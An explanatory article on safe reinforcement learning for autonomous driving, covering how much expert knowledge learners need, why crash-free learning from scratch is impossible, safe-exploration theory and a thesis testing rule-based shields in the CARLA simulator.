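# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving from scratch: why expert knowledge is needed and how far it can be reduced

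## What safe reinforcement learning for driving is, and what counts as prior knowledge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In autonomous driving, researchers apply it mostly to planning, the part of the software that uses a description of the road and traffic to choose steering and acceleration. Safe reinforcement learning also requires harm, such as collisions or driving through red lights, to stay below some limit.

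It is less settled when the learner has to stay below the limit. Javier García's 2015 definition, which *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018) quotes, covers safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" allows a program that crashes thousands of times in training and drives carefully afterwards. Crashes in a simulator do no harm, but on a street they are real, so developers supply expert prior knowledge, which is anything about driving that people give the learner instead of letting it find out by trial and error. This includes traffic rules, recordings of human drivers, a safety driver ready to brake, and less visible things such as a map that already marks the lanes.

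### Rules, imitation and the case for trial and error

Engineers have traditionally written planners as sets of rules, such as keeping a certain gap, stopping at a line or yielding to traffic from the right. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *CaRL* that such planners handle regular driving well. But harder scenarios need special rules, and there is no end to the rare situations on real roads. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner for the CARLA simulator, is an extreme case. It reads the type and parameters of an upcoming emergency from the test software, which a car on a real road cannot do, and for some types it applies a dedicated rule.

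The alternative is imitation learning, which trains a policy (the function, here usually a neural network, that turns what the car observes into steering and acceleration) to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert driving. Its weakness is distribution shift, the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those that the policy's own actions lead to. Suppose the policy steers slightly too far right and the car ends up half a metre from the lane centre. Competent humans rarely drive there, so the recordings hold few examples of how to get back. The policy's next action is therefore less accurate and takes the car further out, and the errors compound. Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi EV, adds that a recording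 holds only one outcome for each scene, even where several actions would have been fine.

A reinforcement learner avoids this problem because it drives during training. When its own actions take it half a metre off-centre, it receives a score for what it does next. However, it has to make errors to learn from them.

### The learning loop in a car that keeps its lane

Lane keeping is a simple task that involves every part of the reinforcement learning loop. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a real car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy, to keep its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road with a human safety driver. The policy started from random weights.

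Formally, the task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. This experiment uses γ = 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

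At each step the policy receives an observation, which here consists of the image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and its steering angle. It outputs an action, here a steering value between −1 and 1 and a target speed. A conventional controller works the throttle to reach that speed. After the car moves, the learner receives a reward equal to the car's forward speed. When the car leaves its lane and cannot recover, the safety driver takes over and the episode ends, so the learner receives no further reward. The total reward over an episode measures how far the car got without human help.

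Then comes the update. The algorithm that Kendall and colleagues chose, deep deterministic policy gradients, keeps a second network beside the policy π. This network, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after action a in state s. Training pushes the critic towards the equation

Q(s, a) = r + γ(1 − d) Q(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the next state, and d equals 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. Take a moment when the car was near the right-hand edge, steered further right, and the driver grabbed the wheel. There d = 1, the second term disappears, and the critic's estimate for steering right at that spot falls to the reward of a single step. The policy's weights then move in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, which here means steering left. Over further updates the low estimate spreads back to the states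 that led to the edge.

During training, the algorithm adds random noise to the car's actions, because a car that only repeated its current best guess would never find a better one. More noise covers more situations but makes the car harder for the safety driver to anticipate, so the team had to balance coverage against predictability.

Recent driving research often uses a different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the two dominant choices. PPO collects a batch of driving data with the current policy and uses it to update the policy several times. It limits how much each update changes the policy, because the batch becomes a poor guide once the policy differs greatly from the one that produced it.

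### Safe while learning, safe once trained

Training-time safety means few crashes while the policy is still learning. Test-time safety means few crashes by the finished policy. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, express both through the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps the reward for progress and adds a separate number, the cost, for harm:

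maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ.

V_r is the expected total reward under policy π, V_c is the expected total cost over a trip, and κ is a limit that people set. If a collision costs 1 and ends the trip, κ = 0.01 permits an average of one crash in a hundred trips. Test-time safety requires only the final policy to satisfy the inequality. Training-time safety requires every policy π₁, π₂, …, π_K produced during training to satisfy it, including early ones that may be little better than a policy with random weights. A stricter variant applies the limit to each step of a trip instead of to an average.

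Xu and colleagues also point out that the constraint makes a difference only when some unsafe policy earns more reward than the best safe one. They call such policies tempting. A car that runs red lights arrives sooner, so a reward for progress creates many such policies.

Safety during training and safety of the finished policy can each exist without the other. The driving policy in *DriveZero* starts from random weights and learns in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, where a collision only ends the simulated run. Its early training is bound to include many collisions, however safely the finished policy drives.

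Conversely, training can be safe without producing a fully reliable policy, but this requires someone or something outside the policy to prevent accidents. In the Twizy experiment, a safety driver did this throughout. One version of the policy, which learned straight from camera pixels, still needed a takeover in its 250-metre test after 35 training episodes, while a version that first compressed the image needed none after 11. A driver in this role is called a guardian, meaning a human or trained expert who takes control when the learner is about to err. A shield does a similar job by computation. It is a run-time check that replaces an action judged unsafe before the car carries it out, for example by braking when the policy's output would accelerate the car into too short a gap. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review article, presents shielding as a remedy for the lack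 of safety guarantees both during and after training. But if developers remove the shield or guardian after training, the policy may meet dangers it had always been kept away from.

Some researchers include prior knowledge in their definition of safe reinforcement learning. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes safe exploration as using external knowledge to modify exploration, which may slow learning or reduce generalisation. Xu and colleagues think it is hard to guarantee safety throughout training without any knowledge of the system, the constraints or the environment.

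### What "from scratch" can mean

A claim that a car learned to drive "from scratch" can mean at least three things: the network started from random weights, with no imitation pretraining; the training used no human driving data of any sort; or the developers wrote no driving rules into the system. Published claims often mean only one of these, and the first is the safest reading if a paper does not elaborate.

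*DriveZero* fits that narrow reading. Its policy starts with random weights, but it learns in scenes taken from recorded human drives. The goal points it is given during training also come from the human driver's later positions in those recordings. The reward scores safety, compliance and comfort, which amounts to driving rules in numerical form.

Titles can mislead in the same way. *TerraTransfer* (2026), subtitled "Learning End-to-End Driving Policies Without Expert Demonstrations", does without demonstrations, but its reward includes terms for lane alignment, lane centring and traffic-rule compliance. By contrast, the policies in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) learn "without any engineered behaviors", but the simulator's images and the correct actions it supplies are both based on real human driving data.

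*SHRED* (2026) uses less prior knowledge than most methods. Simulated vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists learn together from procedurally generated starting positions, without recorded trajectories or an imitation-trained policy to keep their behaviour close to that of humans. People still designed the motion model, the reward and the goals for each type of road user. The Twizy's reward used only speed and the end of the episode, but each takeover still depended on a person's judgement of what counts as unrecoverable driving.

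### Seven places where knowledge enters

Since the phrase settles so little, a better question is where in the loop people have put their knowledge. There are seven entry points.

1. What the car perceives. Some policies work from privileged state, meaning exact positions, speeds and map data from a simulator or labelled log instead of from sensors. The policy in *DriveZero* that learns by trial and error receives up to 96 road users this way, along with a map that already links each traffic light to the stretch of road it governs. A camera-only policy has to work all of that out from pixels.

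2. Its actions and vehicle model. Many lane-change planners in the survey by Li and colleagues choose only between keeping the lane, changing left and changing right, and a separate controller does the steering. The idea of a lane is then part of the action itself. Training in simulation also needs a formula for how the car moves, often a "bicycle model" that reduces the car to one front and one rear wheel.

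3. The reward or cost. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) calls reward shaping, the addition of hints that make good behaviour easier to find, the most common way of building knowledge into reinforcement learning. A bonus for staying near the lane centre is a typical hint. Li and colleagues warn that, in combination with safety terms, it can leave the car crawling behind slow traffic indefinitely. Other designs, as *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes, subtract explicit penalties for traffic violations.

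4. The starting policy. Developers can train a network on human recordings first and let reinforcement learning refine it. Such a car can follow a lane before its first trial.

5. Demonstrations. Recordings can also act on a policy while it learns by reward. *SPACeR* (2025) describes one such method, Human-Regularized PPO, in which a small amount of demonstration data biases the policy towards human-like driving.

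6. Run-time checks or interventions. Shields and guardians belong here. Li and colleagues cite a filter that tests each action against distance limits, lateral limits and predefined traffic rules before the car executes it.

7. The training world. Somebody chooses the roads, the starting positions and the behaviour of everyone else. A learner that has only ever shared the road with cars that brake politely has absorbed an assumption about other drivers that nobody wrote into its reward.

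Traffic in the training world can come from recordings, but recorded cars do not react to the learner. If the learner brakes earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. Traffic can also be simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a hand-written formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) lists IDM among the classical car-following models. *DriveZero* uses an approximation of IDM for most background vehicles and leaves pedestrians on their recorded paths.

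Self-play uses neither. Copies of the same policy control the other road users, so the traffic changes as the policy learns. *SPACeR* names the main drawback: policies trained only with copies of themselves may diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. Many self-play systems therefore add reward conditioning, which gives each simulated driver its own reward weights as an input, so that one network learns many driving styles. *TerraTransfer*, for example, draws every weight at random from a fixed range, separately for each driver in each episode, so one driver may receive a large penalty for a jolt and another almost none. People still choose the reward terms and the ranges of their weights.

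### CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax

The main tests for planners are closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions affect what happens next. An open-loop test only compares the policy's outputs with a recording. It cannot reveal compounding errors because the car never leaves the recorded path.

CARLA is a driving simulator with artificial towns. One of its benchmarks, longest6 v2, has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged near-crash situations. Jaeger and colleagues adapted it from an older benchmark, longest6. The background traffic in v2 drives at up to 80 km/h, two to three times faster than in longest6, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

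CARLA tests report route completion, the percentage of the route that the car covers, and a driving score, which multiplies route completion by a factor that falls with each infraction. Very different driving can earn the same score. An overcautious car that stops halfway without an infraction scores 50, and so does a reckless one that finishes the route with a factor of 0.5. PDM-Lite, the rule-based planner with advance notice of emergencies, completes every route on longest6 v2 but scores only 73. The driving score is therefore not the percentage of trips without a crash, and judging safety also requires the collision counts.

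nuPlan starts from logs of real driving, so its scenes are mostly everyday ones. The policy controls one car. In the non-reactive mode the other vehicles replay what they did in the recording, and in the reactive mode IDM drives them. The closed-loop score runs to 100 and combines safety with progress and comfort. Researchers usually report it on named selections of scenes such as Val14 or the more difficult Test14-hard.

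Waymax, a simulator from the robotaxi company Waymo, also builds its scenes from recorded drives and represents road users as moving boxes, without camera images. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used Waymax and CARLA to test policies trained only on a map of Tartu, Estonia. This is a harder test than driving on the training map again because both the roads and the other drivers are new.

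Results can depend considerably on the traffic used for testing. The Xiaomi team found that training with self-play traffic brought little benefit on nuPlan, which they attribute to the fact that natural interaction brings no advantage with the benchmark's IDM vehicles. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) measured at-fault collisions for self-play policies among other self-play drivers and among IDM vehicles. Training for 100 billion agent steps did not close the gap between the two results. A low collision rate in one kind of simulated traffic is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will perform in another kind, and even weaker evidence of how it will perform among human drivers.

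## Why a learner that knows nothing cannot avoid crashes while it learns

A learner with no knowledge of driving can achieve training-time safety only by luck, and the proof takes a few lines.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a learner has to choose between two actions, A and B. In world 1, A causes a crash and B is harmless. In world 2, it is the other way round. The learner's observations so far are the same in both worlds, so whatever its method, it picks A with the same probability p in both. It therefore crashes with probability p in world 1 and 1 − p in world 2. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. No method can therefore do better in both worlds than tossing a coin, which crashes with probability 1/2 in each.

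*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner cannot avoid all untried actions, because one of them may be the only way to do the task well. For a car, doing nothing is also an action. A parked car is safe but learns little about driving, and a moving car keeps moving if the learner does nothing. The rule "when in doubt, stop" is already driving knowledge, and it is bad advice in the fast lane of a motorway.

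Ten unrelated choices of this kind make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible worlds, one for each pattern of fatal actions. The learner learns nothing about the next choice by surviving the last one, so its probability of surviving all ten, averaged over the worlds, is 1/1,024. In at least one world, the probability is therefore no higher than 1/1,024.

The argument assumes that the harm is irreversible, that nothing warns the learner beforehand, and that one choice carries no information about another. Real roads are less arbitrary than this, and relaxing any of these assumptions makes it easier to learn safely.

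### Resets, warnings and similar situations

If someone can undo the harm, the learner can try both actions and remember the result. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured how much depends on this. If a learner enters a state it can never leave with probability ε_τ at step τ, its chance of still being free after t steps is

(1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁) … (1 − ε_{t−1}).

If the risk of crashing is a constant one in a thousand per step, the probability of not having crashed is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. This probability stays above zero in the long run only if the risk per step shrinks fast enough for the sum of all the risks to remain finite.

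In one simulated task, a robot arm learned with PPO to move objects on a table. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended in a permanent failure rose from 10% to 95% for learners without resets. Learners that were reset after each episode had no permanent failures. Learners without resets also had none when a shelf below the table's edge kept fallen objects within the arm's reach, although objects fell just as often. In a navigation task, algorithms designed for safe reinforcement learning also got trapped more often as the trap grew. These tasks don't involve driving, but a road also has nothing like the shelf to make going over the edge recoverable.

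A warning can come from a person. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. One query solves the two-worlds problem. But a mentor who had to answer all the time would be doing the driving, so the learner must ask less and less often and work out the rest from earlier answers. This requires some link between situations, so the paper assumes that an action the mentor recommends in situation x′ is almost as safe in a similar situation x, with a loss of safety of at most L times the distance between the two.

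This is still not enough to prevent a catastrophe. The proof treats situations as points on a line, cuts the line into many short sections, and applies the two-worlds argument to each one. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and which action is safe varies independently between sections. A learner that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of steps never asks in most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over a long enough run the learner is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, while the mentor never does.

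The paper solves this by also assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn. The learner's extra risk and its rate of asking then both fall towards zero, though they may fall slowly. The bound on the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 queries for n = 1 and about 720,000 for n = 10. A traffic scene has far more than ten dimensions, so the result is more useful as a proof that such learning is possible than as a training plan. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to earning high reward in a world without resets, for a learner that has no prior knowledge and relies on the mentor's.

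### Braking and the point of no return

Driving also offers physical warnings, since an obstacle on the road is usually visible for some time before the car reaches it. These warnings help only if the learner reacts in time.

Take a car that is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 40 m from a stationary obstacle, with no room to steer around it. The brakes slow the car by 6 m/s², and they take effect 0.3 seconds after the command. With v for speed, τ for the delay and b for the deceleration, the stopping distance is

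vτ + v²/(2b) = 20 × 0.3 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 m.

The car stops with about 70 cm to spare. If it cruises for another 0.1 seconds before braking, it travels 2 m further and hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. If the road is a little slippery and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 46 m. A crash is then already unavoidable at 40 m, and even if the car brakes immediately, it hits the obstacle at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). Rule-based shields use safe-distance formulas of this kind.

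*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) distinguishes recoverable from irrecoverable states. An engineer first specifies which states count as safety violations, such as a collision. A state is irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. It is recoverable if at least one sequence of actions avoids a violation indefinitely. The car that cruised 0.1 seconds too long was already in an irrecoverable state when the obstacle was still 38 m away.

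A state is recoverable if the best possible driver could avoid a crash from it, but a given policy may still crash. A policy that never brakes harder than 3 m/s² needs 72.7 m to stop, so it crashes from 60 m even though a better policy would not. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the region where a given policy stays safe from the largest such region that any policy could achieve. Training gradually expands the given policy's region.

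The example also shows why a penalty at impact comes too late. The car passes its last chance to stop 0.03 seconds into its cruise and reaches the obstacle about three seconds later. At ten decisions a second, some thirty actions lie between the error and the penalty. They affect how hard the car hits the obstacle but not whether it does. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large the penalty C must be for the best policy to avoid irrecoverable states, if the learner pays it at every step from the crash onwards:

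C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and H is the largest number of steps possible between an irrecoverable state and the crash. With rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 30, C must exceed 0.35 if γ is 0.99. If γ is 0.9, as in the Twizy experiment, C must exceed 22.6, because discounting gives almost no weight to a crash three seconds away.

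Even a large enough penalty only determines which policy is best in the end. Thomas and colleagues point out that learners without a predictive model typically have to commit some violations before they learn to avoid them. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) applies the penalty earlier, at the step that enters an irreversible state, but this requires labels for which states are irreversible. Thomas and colleagues instead train a model of the environment and use it to look a few steps ahead. In simulated robot tasks, this led to far fewer violations than several methods without a model. However, the model needs data, and their algorithm collects the first batch with a random policy.

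### What safe exploration requires at the start

Theorists call staying safe while learning "safe exploration". *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) notes that stopping the experiment right before an unsafe state is not enough. If the braking experiment ended 2 m from the obstacle, the car would still be moving.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return to a home state. They note that most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that the learner can reach any state from any other and so can recover from any mistake. This assumption often fails. For example, a helicopter that has crashed cannot fly home. They therefore call a policy δ-safe if, whenever somebody interrupts it, a return policy leads back to the home state with probability at least δ.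 A novice pilot has such a return policy when hovering low enough that switching off the engine is harmless.

The return policy has to work without the learner knowing which world it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel describe two equally likely worlds in which the route back from a certain state differs. Entering that state is unsafe, even though a way back exists in both worlds. Planning with the average of the possibilities does not solve the problem. For example, an obstacle may be 43 m away, with the brakes equally likely to decelerate the car at 5 or 6 m/s². A car that plans with 5.5 m/s² expects to stop after 42.4 m, but it has a one-in-two chance of crashing because the actual deceleration may be only 5 m/s².

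To get past the two-worlds argument, their algorithm needs a prior belief about how the environment behaves. The belief must also relate states to one another, so that the learner can find out about a state before visiting it. They call this critical for safety. Even with such a belief, deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Their method uses a stricter condition that is easier to check, so it rules out some safe exploration.

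In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause made the starting knowledge more concrete by giving the learner a set of states that people know to be safe. The learner begins in these states and works outwards, using a Gaussian process to predict which neighbouring states are safe enough to visit next. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts values at untried points from nearby measurements, with a margin of error. The paper tests the method on a rover exploring an unknown map.

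In a made-up example of this kind of expansion, a car has taken a bend at 10 m/s and measured a danger value of 2, where the limit is 4. If the developers assume that the value rises by at most 0.5 per m/s, the car may go up to 14 m/s without having tried it, then measure the danger there and expand the range again. But if the true slope is 1, the danger at 14 m/s is 6 and the car leaves the road. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the smoothness constant, the assumed maximum slope, which people supplied. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the approach to environments with random outcomes, but still relies on a safe starting set and a limit on how fast danger can change.

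In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues used Lyapunov functions to prove safety for continuous states such as position and speed. Lyapunov functions are energy-like quantities that certify that a system will settle down. Wendl, As and colleagues write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) that this method relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step.

Wendl and colleagues replace the safe set with a cautious starting policy, which can come from old data or a simulator. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the cautious policy took over after that action. The estimate is higher where the learned model is uncertain. If the sum is below the limit, the new policy acts; otherwise, the cautious policy does. For example, with a limit of 1 and a cost so far of 0.3, an action with an estimate of 0.5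 goes ahead, but one with an estimate of 0.9 does not. The new policy trains in the learned model, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, so training favours good behaviour that does not trigger the takeover.

A cautious policy is more practical for a car than a complete list of safe states, since a policy that drives slowly and brakes early is easier to obtain. However, the proof requires this policy to be safe in every world that the initial model allows, and the developers must know constants that limit how sharply the dynamics, reward and cost can change. Even then, the guarantee limits only the average cost.

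*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an extension for the case where nobody knows a safe policy in advance. The learner first spends a number of episodes estimating one, and every policy it runs afterwards is safe with high probability. During the estimation phase, the proof only limits how large the violations can be. That may be acceptable for a robot that might overheat a motor, but it is not enough for a car, where one violation can kill someone.

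Starting knowledge also limits what the learner can discover. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires every plan to allow a return to the safe set under all dynamics that still seem possible. Its learner cannot find safe policies that it could reach from the known ones only by trying possibly unsafe ones. Overtaking on a country road may be an example, because a complete overtake can be safe when half of one is not. A learner that extends its manoeuvres a little at a time may therefore never learn to overtake.

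### Why road trials cannot supply the missing experience

Developers could try to collect the missing knowledge on real roads with a safety driver on board, but serious crashes are so rare that even a very long record of driving contains few or none.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far a fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety. If the failure rate per mile is r, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) for small r. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, this chance must be no more than 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the fleet must drive about 3/r miles without a failure.

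The US road safety agency NHTSA (2026) estimates that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. At that rate, the required distance 3/r is about 273 million miles (439 million km) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it. The required distance grows as roads become safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to 488 million km.

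These figures assume a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, and that about 96 people would die over that distance. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but a learner changes its policy with every update, so miles driven by last month's policy are only indirect evidence about this month's.

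A contributor to a system safety mailing list objects, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the RAND calculation is based only on a car's miles without accidents. The contributor argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without "abundant precautions" that justify some confidence before it reaches the road, and that the useful question is how much driving adds to that confidence. This is a fair criticism of the calculation as a guide for manufacturers, but it does not help a learner that knows nothing, because the earlier confidence comes from engineering knowledge that the learner lacks.

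Rarity also makes learning harder. The learner estimates the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the network's weights, by averaging over driving samples. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider the case where only a fraction ρ of the samples contain safety-critical events and the rest contribute only noise. The variance of the average is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the learner could pick out the informative samples. For ρ = 10⁻⁶, that is a factor of at least a million. The informative samples must include near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show which actions prevented a crash.

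The exact factor of a million deserves some caution. It depends on a statistical assumption that Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training, but a policy with random weights crashes constantly then, so crashes are not rare. Even so, an untrained policy on a real road crashes more often than anyone can accept, and by the time it is competent, it has too few crashes to learn from.

### Crashes that harm nobody

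The main reply is that the learner can crash in a simulator, where the next episode starts with an undamaged car. The two-worlds argument no longer applies because the harm is reversible, so the learner can try A, crash, and choose B next time. Developers can also run simulators on a very large scale and stage dangerous situations far more often than they occur in traffic.

The simulator may still be inaccurate. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 6 m/s² and learns that it can wait until it is 40 m from an obstacle before braking. It may do this a million times without a crash. On a road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the same policy hits the obstacle at 28 km/h on its first attempt. The million simulated stops are therefore very weak evidence that the policy is safe on the road.

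Other drivers' behaviour is harder to model than braking, which is easy to measure. Liu and Feng name errors in modelling this behaviour as a cause of gaps between simulation and reality. Dangerous manoeuvres may have a probability of around one in a million, so even a tiny absolute error in that probability can make the real danger several times the simulated danger. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the probability of dangerous outcomes from simulated runs, which avoids hundreds of millions of test miles. But the estimate depends on an assumed distribution of traffic. If real drivers cut in more often than the simulation assumes, the estimate may be wrong even if it is precise.

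The proof by Wendl and colleagues takes this gap into account. It covers starting policies from a simulator, provided that the developers know a limit on how far the simulator's predictions can differ from reality in each situation. Finding that limit requires measurements of real brakes, tyres and drivers, which more simulation cannot replace. Without them, a developer cannot tell whether real-world braking is 6 m/s² or 5 m/s².

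## Safety checks built from rules: shields in simulation

Developers who have measured how well a car brakes can build that knowledge into a shield, which checks before every action whether the car could still stop afterwards. Zoon (2021) tested two such shields in the CARLA simulator for the master's thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*. With these shields, policies starting from random weights trained on two simple driving tasks without a collision.

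The thesis states its goal as a constrained problem:

maximise sp(π_K) subject to col(π_k) = 0 for every k from 1 to K.

Here π_k is the policy in training episode k, π_K is the final policy, sp is the average speed and col is the number of collisions per kilometre. The constraint applies to every episode, so it requires training-time safety with a limit of zero collisions. The goal must include speed because a car that never moves also has no collisions.

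### Two tasks and a learner without a shield

In the first task, the car has to drive straight along an empty road. It observes its speed and its angle to the road, and it can choose one of eleven levels of throttle and brake, or steer fully left or fully right. Any steering takes it off the road, which counts as a collision, so the best policy is full throttle all the way.

In the second task, the car shares a single lane with about ten other vehicles driven by CARLA's autopilot. It cannot steer. It observes its own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed, and it chooses a level of throttle or brake every 1.5 seconds. An episode lasts at most 30 seconds, so a training run of 1,000 episodes contains no more than 20,000 decisions. In both tasks, the reward is −1 for a collision and otherwise the car's speed divided by its maximum speed.

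The learner is a double deep Q-network (DDQN). Its network estimates the value Q(s, a) of each available action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. During updates, one copy of the network selects the best next action and an older copy estimates that action's value. Li and colleagues explain that this separation reduces the tendency of such networks to overestimate action values. The share of random actions falls from 100% at the start of training to zero over the first 65% of the episodes.

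Without a shield, this learner crashes often. Zoon concludes from the simulations that a real car training this way would have collided within a few hundred metres at best, in either task.

### Predicting the next state and testing it

The Safety Checking Shield receives a list of all actions in order of their Q-values, or in random order when the learner is exploring. It executes the first action on the list that passes a safety test, so it changes nothing if the learner's first choice passes.

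The test begins by predicting the car's speed v′ and the gap d′ after one time step:

v′ = v + Ta,

d′ = d − T(v + Ta/2),

where v is the current speed, d is the current gap, a is the acceleration that the action produces and T is the 1.5-second step. The calculation treats the vehicle ahead as stationary, however fast it is really moving. The action passes if the car could then stop with full braking and still have more than 10 m to spare:

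v′²/(2b) + 10 < d′,

where b is the maximum deceleration.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 35 m, and b is 8 m/s². If the learner wants to accelerate at 2 m/s², the predicted speed is 13 m/s and the predicted gap is 17.75 m. Stopping would take 10.6 m, or 20.6 m with the buffer, so the shield blocks the action. If the car keeps its speed instead, the predicted gap is 20 m and the car needs only 16.25 m including the buffer, so the shield allows it.

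In the first task, the test is simpler: the shield blocks all steering.

Zoon argues that the shield is safe because every prediction is either exact or worse than reality. The shield allows an action only if the car could still stop under these predictions, so the car always has at least one safe action left at the next step. The shield thus keeps the car in the recoverable states described in the previous section.

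This argument depends on knowing the true acceleration for every pedal position. CARLA accepts only throttle and brake values, so the shield uses a table of accelerations that a TNO intern had measured for the simulated Tesla Model 3 at speeds up to 27 m/s. As a precaution, it takes the higher of the two nearest measurements. For a real car, the table would also have to cover worn tyres, heavy loads and wet roads. The argument further depends on there being no irregular events, such as a child running into the road or a car coming the wrong way, and the simulated tasks contain none.

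### Staying close to a known safe action

The Safe Initial Policy Shield starts from a policy that can propose a safe action whenever one exists. In the second task, this policy is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with very cautious settings, a minimum gap of 30 m plus the distance the car covers in 4 seconds. When the car and the vehicle ahead both travel at 10 m/s, the IDM aims for a gap of 30 + 4 × 10 = 70 m.

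The shield then uses two distances to calculate how far the learner may depart from the IDM's proposal. The critical distance is just enough to stop with full braking. The safe distance is enough to stop even after one more step of full acceleration. At 10 m/s, with a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s² and the same 10 m buffer, the critical distance is 16.3 m and the safe distance is 41.5 m.

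If the gap is shorter than 16.3 m, the learner may not accelerate more than the IDM proposes. Beyond 41.5 m, it may do anything. In between, the permitted deviation grows linearly with the gap, reaching half its maximum at 28.9 m. This lets the learner improve on the IDM where there is room for error.

The learner is always allowed to brake harder than the IDM, because the thesis assumes that accelerating less is never more dangerous. This assumption is reasonable if only the vehicle ahead matters, but with a lorry close behind, an unnecessary emergency stop could cause a crash.

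Zoon suggests that a policy that proposes one safe action may be easier to build than a model that evaluates every action. But someone still has to know enough about driving to write the policy. In the first task, this policy is a rule to never steer and to use 60% throttle until the car reaches 80% of the speed limit.

### What happened during and after training

For each task, Zoon trained five policies with each shield and five without one. The shielded cars had no collisions in any training run. The unshielded cars stopped leaving the road by the end of the first task, but never completely stopped hitting other vehicles in the second.

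After training, the final policies drove 100 episodes each with the shields switched off. In the first task, none of them had a collision, and all three groups averaged between 22.4 and 22.9 m/s. The rule that served as the safe initial policy reached only 10.2 m/s. In the second task, the policies trained without a shield had 0.2 collisions per kilometre and averaged 5.5 m/s. Those trained with either shield had no collisions and averaged 6.0 m/s. The IDM on its own also had no collisions and averaged 5.2 m/s.

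The shielded learners were better at avoiding crashes even though they had never crashed. One explanation in the thesis is that the shields blocked actions more often than the unshielded car crashed, which gave the shielded learners more examples of dangerous choices. They could learn from these examples only because the training made use of each blocked action.

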